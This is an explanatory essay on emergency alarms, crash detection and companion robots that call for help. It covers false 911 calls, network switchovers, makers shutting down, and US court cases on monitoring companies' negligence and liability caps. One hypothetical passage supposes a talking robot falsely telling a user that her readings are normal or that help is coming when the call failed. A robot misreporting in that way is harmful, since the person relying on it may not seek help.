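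After the two deaths, phone companies signed a charter that the UK government published. They promised not to move a telecare user until the company, the customer or the telecare provider had confirmed that the alarm worked on the new line. A robot maker could copy this standard whenever it changes its servers, software or phone provider. The old network is due to close on 31 January 2027, and in early November 2026 a million lines had still not switched, according to Euronews' *One million UK customers at risk* (2026).

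### Unwanted calls to emergency services

In autumn 2022 Apple added Crash Detection to its new phones and watches. When the sensors indicate a severe car crash, the device sounds an alarm and calls the emergency services unless the user responds within 20 seconds. Skiers who fell set it off, and many did not notice the warning through their winter clothes.

The emergency centre in Summit County, Colorado, which has several ski resorts, received 111 automatic crash calls in November 2022, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to Eastman's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. Two call-takers had to check every one. They rang back, often got no answer, and then sent the ski patrol to the coordinates. Trina Dummer, the centre's interim director, said the number of calls was "desensitizing us a little bit" and told KUNC (2023) that the calls were "diverting essential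 resources away from people who need it". Staff in a Minnesota county with about 5,200 residents spent nearly 30 hours on false calls, Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* reports. One dispatcher works there at a time and also looks after the jail's inmates. A fire department in Nagano, Japan, counted 134 false alarms, mostly from skiers' iPhones, among 919 emergency calls in about five weeks, according to PhoneArena.

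Dispatchers in a different Summit County, in Utah, took three to five such calls a day and asked people to leave the feature on. "We don't mind taking that call," a supervisor said in KSL's *Dispatchers get accidental 911 calls from skiers because of iPhone crash technology*, explaining that a skier might hit a tree and lie unconscious out of sight. The Colorado centre dealt with the same feature and similar callers but took about 17 calls a day in January, so the acceptable rate of unwanted calls depends partly on how many of a maker's customers live in one dispatch area. A robot that a council gives to hundreds of older residents in one town could produce a similar cluster, for instance after a faulty update.

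Apple adjusted Crash Detection in software updates late in 2022. Some resorts put up signs asking skiers to install the latest version or switch the feature off, according to Android Authority's *Apple's Crash Detection is flooding 911 dispatchers with false alarms* (2023). The Colorado count still rose in January, but more skiers and more new phones could explain that, so the monthly totals don't show whether the updates helped.

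Devices have also made false crash calls away from ski slopes and after Apple's first winter. At a music festival in Leicestershire, England, smartwatches made more than 700 calls because they registered energetic dancing as a crash, according to Highways News' *VESOS highlights emergency false alarm identification solutions*. VESOS, the company quoted, sells software for such alerts. Other calls are real. In June 2026 firefighters in Eugene, Oregon, freed a driver trapped on a steep embankment after a watch called 911, according to KLCC's *Smartwatch crash detection leads to rescue on steep embankment in South Eugene* (2026). Dispatchers used to false alerts may respond slowly to a real one. CCS Insight's *The Crash Detection Dilemma*, an analyst's blog post, mentions a British teenager whose iPhone alerted the emergency services after a crash, but help was delayed by minutes because the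 alert was ignored. The post gives few details, so the case is weak evidence.

A monitoring centre keeps most unwanted alarms away from public emergency services. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*, a Czech study of 216 users of an alarm service for older people, counted 4,409 alarms raised by the users and their devices. More than half were accidental, another 508 were tests, and 732 (16.6%) needed the centre to intervene. If every alarm had gone straight to an ambulance service, about five out of six calls would have been unnecessary.

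Some makers send alerts to the user's contacts instead of the emergency services. Garmin's Venu 4 watch can now detect falls all day, not only during chosen activities, and sends a message with the wearer's location to selected contacts (Gangwar, 2026, *Garmin is bringing crucial life-saving and health features to several smartwatches*). This adds no work for dispatchers, but help then depends on whether a contact notices the message.

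### Rules for machines that dial emergency numbers

A US federal law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, bars calls to 911 that use an artificial or recorded voice, except for emergency purposes. The exception covers a robot's call to report a real collapse. It less clearly covers a call made because someone is asleep on the sofa, although a court would probably be reluctant to penalise an honest mistake.

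Some states go further, including Illinois, whose Emergency Telephone System Act prohibits connecting an automatic alarm or mechanical dialler that calls 911 directly. Such rules date from burglar alarms that played a taped message over the phone line, and companies now sell phones and watches nationwide that call 911 automatically. Still, a maker planning a robot that dials 911 through a home phone service would have to check the law state by state, or send its alarms to a monitoring centre whose staff make the call.

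Many US cities also charge the owners of burglar alarms for repeated false alarms. Under a similar rule for robots, an 84-year-old owner would have to pay for false alarms caused by a threshold that the manufacturer chose.

The European Union took the opposite approach for cars and required automatic emergency calls. Since 31 March 2018, new car models have had to carry eCall, which dials 112, the European emergency number, after a serious crash, sends the location and vehicle type, and opens a voice connection to the car. An occupant can also trigger it with a button. A car maker may route the calls to a private service centre, but the car must switch to 112 if that service doesn't work, and it must warn the occupants if a critical fault would prevent the call. A backup route and a fault warning make just as much sense for a home robot that calls for help.

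Even eCall, a regulated system, produces many unwanted calls. RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) reports that in the UK in 2024, people pressed the button in more than 85% of cases, and about three quarters of those calls were false alarms, compared with about a third of automatic calls. The automatic trigger did better partly because it often relies on the airbags, which rarely go off without a real impact. A robot has no signal as clear as an airbag for a collapse in the living room, so the lower false-alarm rate of automatic eCalls is a poor guide to how accurate a robot could be. The standard format does make eCalls easier to study. In Finland, Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues (2026) used emergency-centre data to assess how eCall had worked and how it had affected dispatchers between 2019 and 2023.

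### When the maker or the network stops

A home robot that relies on its maker's servers can stop working even if its hardware is sound. Embodied, a US company, sold Moxie, a talking robot for children, for several hundred dollars. In December 2024 it announced that a funding round had collapsed, that it was closing, and that Moxie would stop working when the servers shut down. Its engineers later released software that let owners with technical skills run the robot from their own computer. Jibo, an earlier tabletop companion, lost most of its functions after its maker failed and a later owner closed the servers. Neither robot called for help in emergencies, so the losses were limited to money and companionship.

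If an alarm robot shut down this way, its user might have a machine that still lights up and moves but can no longer call anyone. The maker's obvious duty is to warn the user early and to make the robot announce that it can't get help. That duty may be hard to enforce if the company is insolvent, because a claimant may recover little unless the company is insured. The family may also have to find a replacement within days.

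British telecare offers the closest evidence on alarms that stay in use after the phone service they were built for is replaced. An analogue alarm on a digital line often works intermittently, which can lead its owner to think it is reliable. *Closing the Gaps*, a policy article from the UK consumer group Which?, cites call failure rates of 2.3% to 3.4% from the telecare trade association, 5% from a consultancy, and up to 11.5% in particular cases. There is no comparison with failure rates on analogue lines, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with the switch to digital.

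Companies kept selling the units anyway. Ministers wrote to telecare providers in August 2024 to object, and the government repeated in a February 2025 plan that sales should stop. Which? found that three in seven of the largest providers were still selling analogue devices to consumers. The trade association's quality scheme prohibits this, but membership is voluntary. Which? argues that an alarm about to lose its main function may not meet the legal requirement that goods be fit for purpose, and that a seller who doesn't mention the problem may be misleading buyers. The same arguments would apply to a robot maker that kept selling units after deciding to close the service.

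eCall has this problem too. Many cars on the road make emergency calls over 2G or 3G networks that European operators are closing, and a car often outlasts a generation of mobile networks. A robot with a built-in mobile connection could lose its link in the same way.

### Failures that nobody reports

The FDA adds an entry to its recall database only after a firm begins to correct or remove a product, so a fault that the firm never finds or never acts on doesn't appear there. A robot that isn't a medical device is normally left out, even if it is recalled.

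The Lifeline recall suggests how many failures could go unnoticed. By the usual estimates, about a third of older people fall each year. If the 20,201 pendants had been in use for an average of six weeks before the company found the error, their wearers would have had close to 800 falls. The number of wearers left without help was probably lower, because some pendants may still have been with resellers, and many wearers who fell could have pressed the button. Even so, the absence of reported injuries is weak evidence that nobody lay on the floor waiting for a call the pendant never made. Families who found a wearer after a fall might have assumed it was too gentle to trigger the pendant.

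Privately bought alarms are even harder to track. Britain has no central list of private telecare users, and some people own units that ring a relative directly, so no monitoring centre can notice when the units stop sending signals. Home robots that alert only a chosen contact have the same problem.

Philips could look for the heart events it had missed because it had kept the recordings and could analyze them again. A robot that deletes its camera and radar data within hours protects its owner's privacy, but if it missed her collapse, neither the manufacturer nor her family's lawyer would have any data to re-examine. Keeping only a short log of what the robot detected, what it asked and whom it tried to call would preserve much of the evidence without storing pictures of her bedroom, though the log wouldn't show a fall that the sensors never registered.

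## Court cases about alarms that were answered badly

In each of two American cases, a sick woman pressed her alarm button and the signal got through, but the company that answered made a mistake that delayed her treatment. Both women died. A federal judge in Georgia decided that a jury should hear the first family's negligence claim, while a federal appeals court applying Michigan law limited the second family to $500. The courts disagreed about whether an alarm company owes its user any care beyond what the contract promises, and a robot maker would face the same question.

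### Twenty-seven minutes in Columbus, Georgia

Loretta Lewis had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition that makes breathing difficult. In 2019 a nurse suggested that she get a medical alert device. She and her son, Eric Brown, searched online and chose a MedScope America pendant, which she got through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. MedScope had hired another company, AvantGuard Monitoring Centers, to answer its alarms. On 11 December 2019 Lewis was home alone with the doors locked when she found she could not breathe. The times below come from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *Brown v. MedScope America Corporation* (2023).

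| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:42:08 | Lewis presses the button |
| 11:43:16 | An AvantGuard operator answers |
| 11:43:38 | The operator calls the local 911 centre and reports that Lewis has trouble breathing |
| 11:45:36 | The operator returns to the line with Lewis and can't hear her |
| 11:46:19 | The 911 centre sends an ambulance |
| 11:50:39 | The paramedics arrive |
| 11:53:18 | They report that they have tried both doors and nobody answers |
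| 11:58:41 | The 911 centre sends a fire engine to get them in |
| 12:00:15 | The AvantGuard operator calls 911 again, then starts phoning Lewis's relatives |
| 12:02:01 | The fire crew arrives, and a firefighter later climbs in through a bedroom window |
| 12:08:57 to 12:13:00 | The paramedics start treating Lewis (records differ on the time) |

The firefighter found Lewis on the floor, still breathing and trying to talk. She went into cardiac arrest and died three days later.

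The operator stayed on a silent line for almost fifteen minutes without telling anyone that she had lost contact. She had not asked Lewis whether anyone could let the crew in. MedScope's file listed no keyholder, and the companies produced no evidence that they had ever asked for one. A 911 supervisor testified that if the operator had reported the lost contact, the 911 centre would have sent a fire engine immediately. The engine took a little over three minutes to get there, so one sent with the ambulance would have arrived at about the same time as the ambulance. If the firefighters had taken just as long to get inside, treatment would have started about twelve minutes earlier. Brown's medical expert thought that treatment when the paramedics first arrived could have prevented the cardiac arrest, though causation would still have needed proof at trial. AvantGuard normally keeps recordings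 of all its calls, but it lost the recording of this one.

### Why the judge wanted a jury

MedScope and AvantGuard asked Judge Clay Land for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. They argued that they owed Lewis only what her contract promised, "reasonable efforts" to notify an emergency agency or her contacts by telephone. On a narrow reading, they had kept that promise, because the operator called 911 only 22 seconds after answering.

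Under Georgia law, a customer can sue for negligence over a broken contract if the company violated a duty that exists independently of the contract. Such a duty can arise from the relationship between the parties, the company's line of business or the nature of the harm. Judge Land relied on the undertaking rule in section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US common law that does not itself bind courts. The rule covers anyone who takes on a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person. They must perform it with reasonable care, and they are liable for physical harm caused by failing to do so if the failure increased the risk of that harm or if the harm happened because the other person relied on the service.

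Section 324A of the Restatement extends the rule to third parties, so a company that agrees with one party to provide protective services can owe a duty of care to another person whom those services are meant to protect. This matters for AvantGuard, which had a contract with MedScope but not with Lewis.

Lewis clearly relied on the service, since she pressed the pendant instead of dialling 911. A jury could conclude that a 911 operator who lost contact with a caller unable to breathe would have sent the fire engine at once. The usual defence, that the victim would have been no better off without the service, is weak against someone who gave up a better alternative to use it.

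MedScope's advertising helped the family show what the company had undertaken to do. MedScope promised "9-1-1 certified response operators" on its website, but the operator who took Lewis's call was not certified. It also promised there that if the operator could not establish communication, it would send help and notify emergency contacts. In a YouTube video, a woman who has fallen presses her pendant, and an operator answers immediately and promises to send someone. Judge Land found that a jury could read all this as a promise of help at least as fast as 911. MedScope argued that it aimed the material at case managers who refer patients, and that the 2013 video showed an obsolete device. But anyone could watch the video or read the site, and MedScope did not state in either that the material was for case managers or that the device was obsolete.

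The same advertising supported claims under two Georgia consumer-protection laws, one specific to older and disabled people. Law360's docket summary, *Brown v. MedScope America Corporation*, notes that a Georgia federal court had dismissed such claims against the dispatching company in April 2022. The judge let the claims against MedScope, which had done the advertising, go to trial.

Law360 reports that the companies settled, according to a filing on 26 February 2024, a week before the trial term was due to begin. No jury decided whether the companies owed Lewis a duty, whether they were careless or whether the delay killed her. Judge Land had to read the evidence in the family's favour, and he decided only that a reasonable jury could have found for them. His ruling ended the companies' chance of winning without a trial. As a trial judge's ruling, it does not bind other judges, though they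 may find his reasoning persuasive.

### The $250 clause

Lewis's contract contained a limitation clause that capped MedScope's liability at $250 for any injury caused by poor installation or servicing, or by the system failing to work properly. Judge Land gave two reasons for refusing to apply it.

First, Georgia courts let a business limit its liability for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a jury could find that the companies had been grossly negligent. The contract chose Pennsylvania law, but the judge would not apply a more lenient Pennsylvania rule that conflicted with Georgia's public policy. Second, MedScope had called the $250 "liquidated damages", meaning a sum the parties agree on in advance as a substitute for the actual loss. Georgia enforces such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the probable loss, and $250 is obviously not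 a reasonable estimate of the loss a woman with lung disease could suffer from a delayed ambulance. The judge did not discuss whether the clause, which named only MedScope, covered a mistake by AvantGuard's operator.

*Georgia Law Needs Clarification* (2017) criticizes the gross negligence exception, tracing it to a 1977 telephone company case in which the contract itself made an exception for gross negligence. According to the article, later courts overlooked this and turned one contract's wording into a general rule. Georgia courts could still abandon the exception, which would undo Judge Land's reasoning on gross negligence but not on liquidated damages.

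A clause can also fail because it is hard to find. This happened in *Monitronics International, Inc. v. Velma Veasley* (2013), a Georgia Court of Appeals burglar alarm case that Judge Land cited. Sensors in Veasley's house went off repeatedly one morning in March 2006 while she was at work. Monitronics, which monitored the alarm, called the police and her sister but never dialled her work extension, although it had the number. The police eventually refused to come again unless somebody with a key met them. When Veasley got home at about 7:25 pm, the alarm sounded again and a Monitronics representative phoned her. The representative could see the day's earlier alarms but didn't mention them, and said the door she had used probably lacked a delay timer. Veasley stayed in the house, where an intruder was hiding. He threatened her with a knife, forced her into her car, drove her around for hours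 and raped her.

The jury awarded $9 million, which the judge reduced to $8.64 million because the jury had found Veasley 4% at fault. Unlike Brown, this case went through a trial and an appeal, so it is much stronger evidence of how much an alarm company can have to pay. The trial judge did not let the jury consider whether Monitronics had performed its contract carelessly. The negligence claim concerned the telephone call, in which Monitronics chose to explain the alarm and reassured Veasley with incomplete information. The appeals court agreed that this was an undertaking, and cited Veasley's testimony that she would have left the house if she had known about the earlier alarms.

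The jury also found that Monitronics had not been grossly negligent, so Veasley could not use the gross negligence exception to avoid her contract's $250 cap. The appeals court still rejected the cap, because Georgia requires such clauses to be explicit and prominent. This one was on the back of a one-page contract, in the same small type as most of the text, after a long passage about police and fire departments. Georgia's Supreme Court declined to review the decision in November 2013, which the law firm Sutherland (2013) called somewhat surprising because the appeals judges had been divided. Security Systems News' *Contract chat exculpatory and limitation liability clauses* reports that Ken Kirschenbaum, a lawyer for the alarm industry, rewrote some of his standard contracts after the case.

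A more prominent liability clause can decide a case. *Prominent liability clause protects an alarm company that failed to respond*, an article in the security trade magazine SDM, describes another Georgia lawsuit, over a woman with Alzheimer's disease who wandered out of her home and died of hypothermia. Her alarm had gone off, but the company did not contact her niece and neighbour as instructed. Her contract had a section headed "LIMITATION OF LIABILITY", which stated several times, in capitals, that she gave up the right to sue. The court enforced it and dismissed every claim, including the one for fraudulent misrepresentation. The family got nothing, compared with Veasley's $8.64 million, although the company's failure to call the listed contacts was at least as clear.

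These rules concern US state law. In the European Union, a manufacturer can't use a contract term to limit its liability for injury under product liability law.

### Answering for the monitoring contractor

MedScope also argued that any carelessness was AvantGuard's, and that AvantGuard was an independent contractor. A Georgia statute generally protects a business from liability for its contractors' negligence, unless the contractor's wrongful act violates a duty the business accepted in an express contract. MedScope had promised Lewis in writing that it would monitor her pendant and make reasonable efforts to notify the emergency services, so it remained liable if AvantGuard did the work carelessly.

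Lewis would have had little reason to know that a second company was involved, because AvantGuard told its operators to answer as MedScope. A robot maker that hires another company to do the monitoring under the maker's brand would be in a similar position to MedScope. A maker whose contract promises only to pass alerts to a named outside centre would have a better defence under the Georgia statute, because it would have accepted a smaller duty.

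### A wrong address and a $500 limit

Veronica Barker could not speak after treatment for cancer of the larynx. In 2004 her son, Dwight Spengler, signed a contract with the security company ADT for an alarm in her home and a portable call button. Because she couldn't explain an emergency to an operator, ADT was supposed to phone him if she pressed the button. She pressed it in October 2005, and ADT gave the ambulance dispatchers the wrong address, which delayed the ambulance by about sixteen minutes. When the crew arrived, her heart had no electrical activity, and she later died in hospital.

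Spengler argued that ADT had committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence for which the law allows compensation outside a contract. The trial court rejected that claim but found that ADT had breached the contract, and it awarded him the contract's maximum of $500. In *Spengler v. ADT Security* (2007), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, upheld both rulings. It reasoned that under Michigan law, a company that breaks a contract can be liable for negligence only if it also violated a duty separate from the contract. The court found no such duty, because ADT's obligation to send an ambulance promptly to the right place "emanated only from the contract".

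The court did not discuss the undertaking rule or the fact that Barker, whom the service was meant to protect, had not signed the contract. It also did not decide whether the $500 cap was too unfair to enforce, because Spengler first raised that argument on appeal. The ruling binds lower federal courts on the negligence question, but it is a poor guide to whether the cap would survive a properly argued challenge.

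Other federal courts have reached similar results in alarm cases. A lawyer's article for Law360 describes a case in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, found that ADT's obligations came only from its contract and upheld the contract's cap on liability despite an allegation of gross negligence. Georgia law also requires a duty separate from the contract. In a property insurer's suit over an ADT water sensor, described in Butler's *Pre Loss Subrogation*, the court noted that a customer could sue in tort only if ADT had also breached a duty imposed by law. The disagreement is over where such a duty can come from. Judge Land accepted that a company can create one by undertaking to protect someone and advertising that it will.

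### One judge's case against the Spengler rule

The clearest argument between the two views came in the Sixth Circuit's *RAM Int'l, Inc. v. ADT Sec. Services, Inc* (2014). Burglars cut the phone lines of a Michigan shop and took about $1 million worth of jewellery. The shop said ADT received signals that night and alerted nobody. Two of the three judges followed Spengler and dismissed the negligence claim. They accepted that Michigan protects strangers whom a contractor injures while doing its work, but held that a customer has to rely on its contract, which in this case capped ADT's liability at $1,000.

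The majority also rejected the gross negligence claim because it had found no duty. Michigan does not let a company limit its liability for gross negligence, which its courts define as conduct so reckless that it shows a substantial lack of concern for whether anyone gets hurt. But gross negligence, like ordinary negligence, requires a duty of care. A customer who can't show a separate duty therefore also loses the main argument against the cap.

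Judge Jane Stranch dissented. She agreed that no law had forced ADT to protect the shop, but argued that once ADT took on the job, the law required it to use ordinary care, even if it had done the work for free. She thought the majority had confused the source of the duty with the facts of the case. The contract explained why ADT was watching the shop, but the duty to do so carefully came from the common law. She also pointed out that companies would not need clauses limiting their liability for negligence if they could not be liable for it, and that the majority's rule would let a company be grossly careless towards its own customers with impunity. She cited more than a century of Michigan decisions and a leading textbook that criticises Spengler by name.

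As the lead opinion in a later case explains, the majority's rule stops customers from using a negligence claim to escape a limit they agreed to. An alarm company charges a modest fee and doesn't know how much jewellery is in the safe, while the shop can insure its stock. That reasoning is much less convincing for Barker, because insurance could hardly have got an ambulance to her door on time.

RAM also shows that a contract can defeat a claim based on advertising. The shop complained that ADT had advertised 24-hour monitoring by trained professionals, and the judges agreed that such statements were too specific to dismiss as sales talk. But the shop had signed a clause saying it was not relying on any of ADT's advertisements. The majority held that it could not reasonably have relied on them, so the false advertising claim failed. If Lewis's contract had contained a similar clause and her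 case had been in Michigan, the website that helped her son's case so much might have counted for little.

### Michigan law since then

Federal judges in these cases have to predict how Michigan's own courts would rule, and those courts have moved towards Stranch's view, though not consistently. In *Loweke v. Ann Arbor Ceiling & Partition Co, LLC* (2011), an electrician was injured at an airport building site when cement boards that another contractor had leaned against a wall fell on him. The lower courts dismissed his claim because handling the boards was part of the other contractor's contract, but the Michigan Supreme Court reversed. It held that judges should ask whether the contractor owed the injured person any legal duty apart from the contract, such as the common-law duty to use due care in an undertaking. The court called this a clarification, but *Michigan Supreme Court Clarifies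 Fultz Decision*, a commentary from the law firm Plunkett Cooney, argued that it had changed the law.

Loweke protects people who did not sign the contract. Barker had not signed her son's contract with ADT, so if a case like hers came up now, her estate's lawyer could argue that she was in the electrician's position and that the contract didn't take away any duty ADT owed her. That argument was harder to make in 2007. After Loweke, the majority in RAM kept the Spengler rule for customers who had signed.

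The Michigan Supreme Court returned to the subject in July 2026 in *Bowerman v. Red Oak Management Co., Inc* (2026). A 75-year-old woman had broken her ankle in a trench that a contractor left unmarked outside a building for elderly and disabled tenants. The court repeated that anyone who undertakes a task must use due care, and ruled that a jury could find the contractor careless. Her prior knowledge of the trench could reduce her damages but did not defeat her claim. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports that two dissenting justices would have limited a contractor's duty to the time when it is doing the work. An alarm service operates continuously, so that objection would be less of an obstacle for its users. But Bowerman, like the electrician, had no contract with the company she sued.

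Recent rulings conflict on whether people who do have a contract can sue for negligence. In December 2025, the Michigan Court of Appeals revived a negligence claim by homeowners against their heating oil supplier, whose driver had pumped about 286 gallons into a 275-gallon tank and flooded the house (*Farm Bureau Mutual Insurance Co of Mi v. Blarney Castle Oil Co*, 2025). A week later, the Sixth Circuit rejected a negligence claim against an accounting firm that had wired a client's money to a fraudster (*Coffee Cap. & Dev., LLC v. RPT Restaurant Acct. Servs., LLC*, 2025). Each of the three judges wrote an opinion. One relied on Spengler and RAM. Another thought the undertaking argument "has some legs" but that the client had raised it too late.

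In August 2026, the same three Michigan appeals judges reached different results in two homeowners' lawsuits within two days, according to summaries by the State Bar of Michigan. They allowed homeowners to sue a flooring company that had allegedly spread asbestos through their house. Then, with one judge dissenting in part, they held that a claim over a badly installed heating and cooling system was a matter for contract law, although the homeowners had a contract with the main builder, not with the installer they were suing.

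The oil, the asbestos and the trench all made a place more dangerous, while the heating system just didn't work properly. If that is the dividing line, alarm cases are hard to classify. A company that ignores a signal has failed to deliver a service. One that sends the ambulance to the wrong street has done something careless, but it has made the patient worse off only if she would otherwise have got help sooner.

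### A robot that promises to call for help

Suppose the maker of the robot in the opening example advertises that the robot calls for help if you fall. The son orders it, accepts the terms on his phone and registers it at his own address. His mother collapses, the robot alerts the maker's monitoring centre, and the centre sends the ambulance to the son's house.

A judge who followed Brown would probably leave the case to a jury. The advertisement would help show what the maker had undertaken to do, and the centre began doing it when it answered the alarm. A jury could find it careless to use the buyer's address without checking where the robot was. If the maker's own terms promised monitoring, the maker could not pass the blame to the centre.

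Reliance would be harder to prove than in Lewis's case, because Lewis could have dialled 911 but the woman on the floor couldn't have phoned anyone. Her family would have to show that the robot had replaced some other protection, such as a pendant or her son's evening phone call. If it had replaced nothing, the maker would argue that a late ambulance was better than none. The family could answer that the wrong address increased her risk compared with a call handled carefully. US courts have not settled whether the undertaking rule should compare a careless service with a careful one or with no service at all. When a person could not have called for help herself, the whole claim may depend on which comparison the court uses.

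In a federal court applying Michigan law, the maker would cite Spengler, where the facts were almost the same. The family would cite Loweke and point out that the mother had signed nothing. If she had ordered the robot herself, the court would be more likely to limit her to a contract claim and any cap in the terms. It seems perverse that she would be better protected because her son, rather than she, clicked "accept", and this is one of the stronger reasons to think Stranch was right. A maker could also respond by adding a term that requires the son to reimburse it for any claim his mother brings.

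The terms would matter in Georgia too. A liability cap buried in a long document that the son scrolled through on his phone could be unenforceable for the same reason as the one on the back of Veasley's contract, while one shown on its own screen in large type could be enforced. To overcome a prominent cap, the family would need to prove gross negligence. One wrong address is unlikely to be enough, but the argument would be much stronger if the centre had already sent several ambulances to buyers' homes by mistake and the maker had not changed its sign-up form.

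A robot that talks creates a further risk for its maker. In Veasley's case, Monitronics became liable because of what its representative told her on the phone. If a robot told a woman with chest pain that her readings looked normal, or that help was on its way when the call had failed, she might decide not to phone anyone herself. Her reliance would be as direct as Lewis's was when she pressed her pendant, and the robot's log might record the exact words. The maker could object that no human being had reassured her, since these rulings all concern mistakes by people or companies that staffed an alarm service. That objection looks weak if the maker designed the robot to answer medical questions, and stronger if the user had coaxed a medical opinion out of a robot sold only for conversation.

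A maker that sells a robot outright, without a subscription or a monitoring centre, could also argue that it supplied a product and never took on the task of protecting anyone. That argument would be harder to make for a robot lent under a subscription, like ElliQ. But ElliQ's terms rule out calls to 911, so a claimant would have to find a promise of protection elsewhere.

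## Court cases about devices that missed the emergency

Rosemary Blair, an 83-year-old woman in Lutz, Florida, had a Philips Lifeline pendant with AutoAlert, the company's automatic fall detection. She fell in November 2014, and the pendant did not react. Her son Steven found her on the floor about 24 hours later, and she died soon afterwards. In the Loretta Lewis and Veronica Barker cases, a signal reached a company that then mishandled it. Blair's son had to build a case around a device that sent no signal, and families who sue over a robot that misses an emergency will usually be in his position.

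### A pendant advertised as catching 95% of falls

Steven Blair sued Philips in November 2016 for strict liability, negligence and breach of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which lets consumers sue over misleading advertising. SaintPetersBlog's *Lutz woman dies after falling, son blames Lifeline* reports that he had tested the device after his mother's death, and that it neither detected any falls nor contacted Philips. He also accused the company of having no safeguard to reveal when a unit had stopped working. A company whose devices are always online could provide one cheaply by checking for units that have stopped communicating.

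In *Blair v. Philips Electronics North America Corporation* (2017), Philips asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss only the advertising claim. Judge James Moody refused, but he limited the claim to two statements. The first was that Lifeline products could detect more than 95% of falls. The second was that a gradual slide from a chair might go undetected, though the judge suspected that Blair had not meant to challenge that one. He decided only that Philips had fair notice of the claim. No ruling on whether the pendant was defective seems to have been published, and the case may have settled. In another alarm case, Claims Journal (2011) reports that ADT reached a confidential settlement, which the family's lawyer called substantial, over a burglar alarm that failed before an ex-boyfriend shot and killed Teri Lee and her partner.

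Robot makers will want to advertise a detection rate like the one Philips claimed for its pendant, "greater than 95 percent of many types of falls". Philips based this figure on the undetected falls that US subscribers had reported to it between January and July 2012. This made the pendant look better than it was, because the count left out subscribers who got up after an undetected fall and told nobody, and those whose families never connected their deaths with the pendant. On another page of its website, Philips warned that AutoAlert did not detect all falls and told users to press the button if they could.

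A pendant that detects 95% of falls still misses one in twenty, so a single miss doesn't prove that the advertisement was false or the pendant defective. The son's own tests were better evidence. If the unit detected nothing, it was probably broken, which would be a manufacturing defect whatever the design's normal miss rate. A family whose robot worked as designed but missed one fall would have a harder case. They would have to show that the real detection rate was well below the promised one, or that a better design was available, and the manufacturer would hold most of the evidence for either.

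### Suing over the product instead of the service

Beverly Green was injured after a false alarm, but her lawsuit against ADT is also relevant to missed emergencies because the rule that defeated Barker's son did not defeat all of it. ADT phoned Green at 2:30 one morning to say that its system had detected an intruder and that it was calling the police. She called 911 herself, then tried to climb out of her bedroom window to reach her car. She fell and broke her ankle so badly that surgeons had to insert metal plates. There was no intruder; a wire in the control box had come loose.

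In *Green v. ADT LLC* (2016), Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Green's general negligence claim. ADT had agreed by contract to install, maintain and monitor the system, and Green had not identified any separate duty to do those things carefully. Her gross negligence argument failed for the same reason. The contract claim survived, but the judge capped it at the $371.40 in fees Green had paid over the previous twelve months.

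Green's product claims went ahead. A manufacturer's duty to sell a safe product exists apart from its contract with the buyer, so Green could argue that the control box had a manufacturing defect and that ADT should have warned her about false alarms. ADT had asked to apply the $371.40 cap only to the contract and general negligence claims. The judge had to assume that Green's allegations were true, and she noted that ADT might still win, because the system had apparently worked for ten years.

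The warning claim depended on what ADT could have known. Under California's strict liability rule, a company must warn of risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when it sold the product. Under the negligence rule, it must warn of risks that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known and warned about. Green argued that ADT's claims files, warranty returns and customer complaints had alerted it to the problem, and that argument was enough at that stage.

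A robot maker would probably have much more revealing files, including test results and logs from individual robots. If its own trials had shown that the robot misses people who fall behind the bed, the maker could hardly call that risk unknowable. It would need a warning that buyers notice, and "may not detect all falls" might be too vague when the maker knows which falls the robot misses. A product liability claim would not have helped Lewis's son, though, because her pendant worked and the operator made the mistake.

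### Proving that the miss made a difference

A family that proves a defect must also prove that it caused the harm, and two families lost on that point. VNA Healthcare, a home care organisation, had installed a Lifeline system for Catherine Nuckols, who was 88 and lived alone in Glastonbury, Connecticut. In July 2011 a police officer forced his way in and found her dead in a hallway near the bathroom. She was wearing her help button, and a red light was flashing on the base unit, as it does after somebody presses for help. Phone records suggested that her telephone had been off the hook for a long time. Her sister, Diana Theodore, argued that VNA should have fitted a special socket that would have let the alarm take over the line.

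This was unusually good evidence that someone had used an alarm and it had not got through. But in Theodore v. Lifeline, the trial judge directed a verdict for both companies after several days of testimony, taking the decision away from the jury because the evidence could not support a verdict for Theodore. The Connecticut Appellate Court upheld that ruling in 2017.

The problem was that the cause of death was uncertain. Nuckols had probably suffered bleeding in her digestive tract. An ambulance crew member testified that she had often treated such bleeds successfully, and the crew had reached the home in only three minutes. But nobody had performed an autopsy, and Nuckols's doctor could not say whether the bleed, a stroke or a heart attack had killed her. Asked whether Nuckols would have lived if the call had gone through, he said any answer would be speculation "based on so many maybes".

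Theodore also relied on the undertaking rule, which covers carelessness that increases the risk of harm, and argued that it required less proof of causation. The appeals judges disagreed because the rule makes a company liable only for harm "resulting from" its carelessness. They also rejected a smaller claim for what Nuckols suffered while she waited, because nobody could show how long she lived after pressing the button or whether she was conscious.

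Grace Aoki's daughters had even less evidence. Aoki was 84, legally blind and seriously ill with kidney and heart disease, and she had a MobileHelp pendant in her home in Honolulu. Her daughters were last in touch with her at 6:30 pm on 24 November 2019. The next day she missed their weekly meeting at a shopping mall. They found her on her bedroom floor, with a trail of dried blood leading from the living room, and called 911 at 11:21 am.

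In *Aoki v. Mobilehelp, LLC* (2022), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ended the case without a trial. MobileHelp had received no signal from Aoki's devices that day, which could mean either that she never pressed a button or that she pressed one and it failed. Her daughters believed that she would have tried, but the judge called this speculation. General statistics support the judge's view. *Challenges in the PREHOSPITAL emergency management of geriatric trauma patients*, a review of research on injured older people, reports that 97% of the call alarms that fallers owned went unused.

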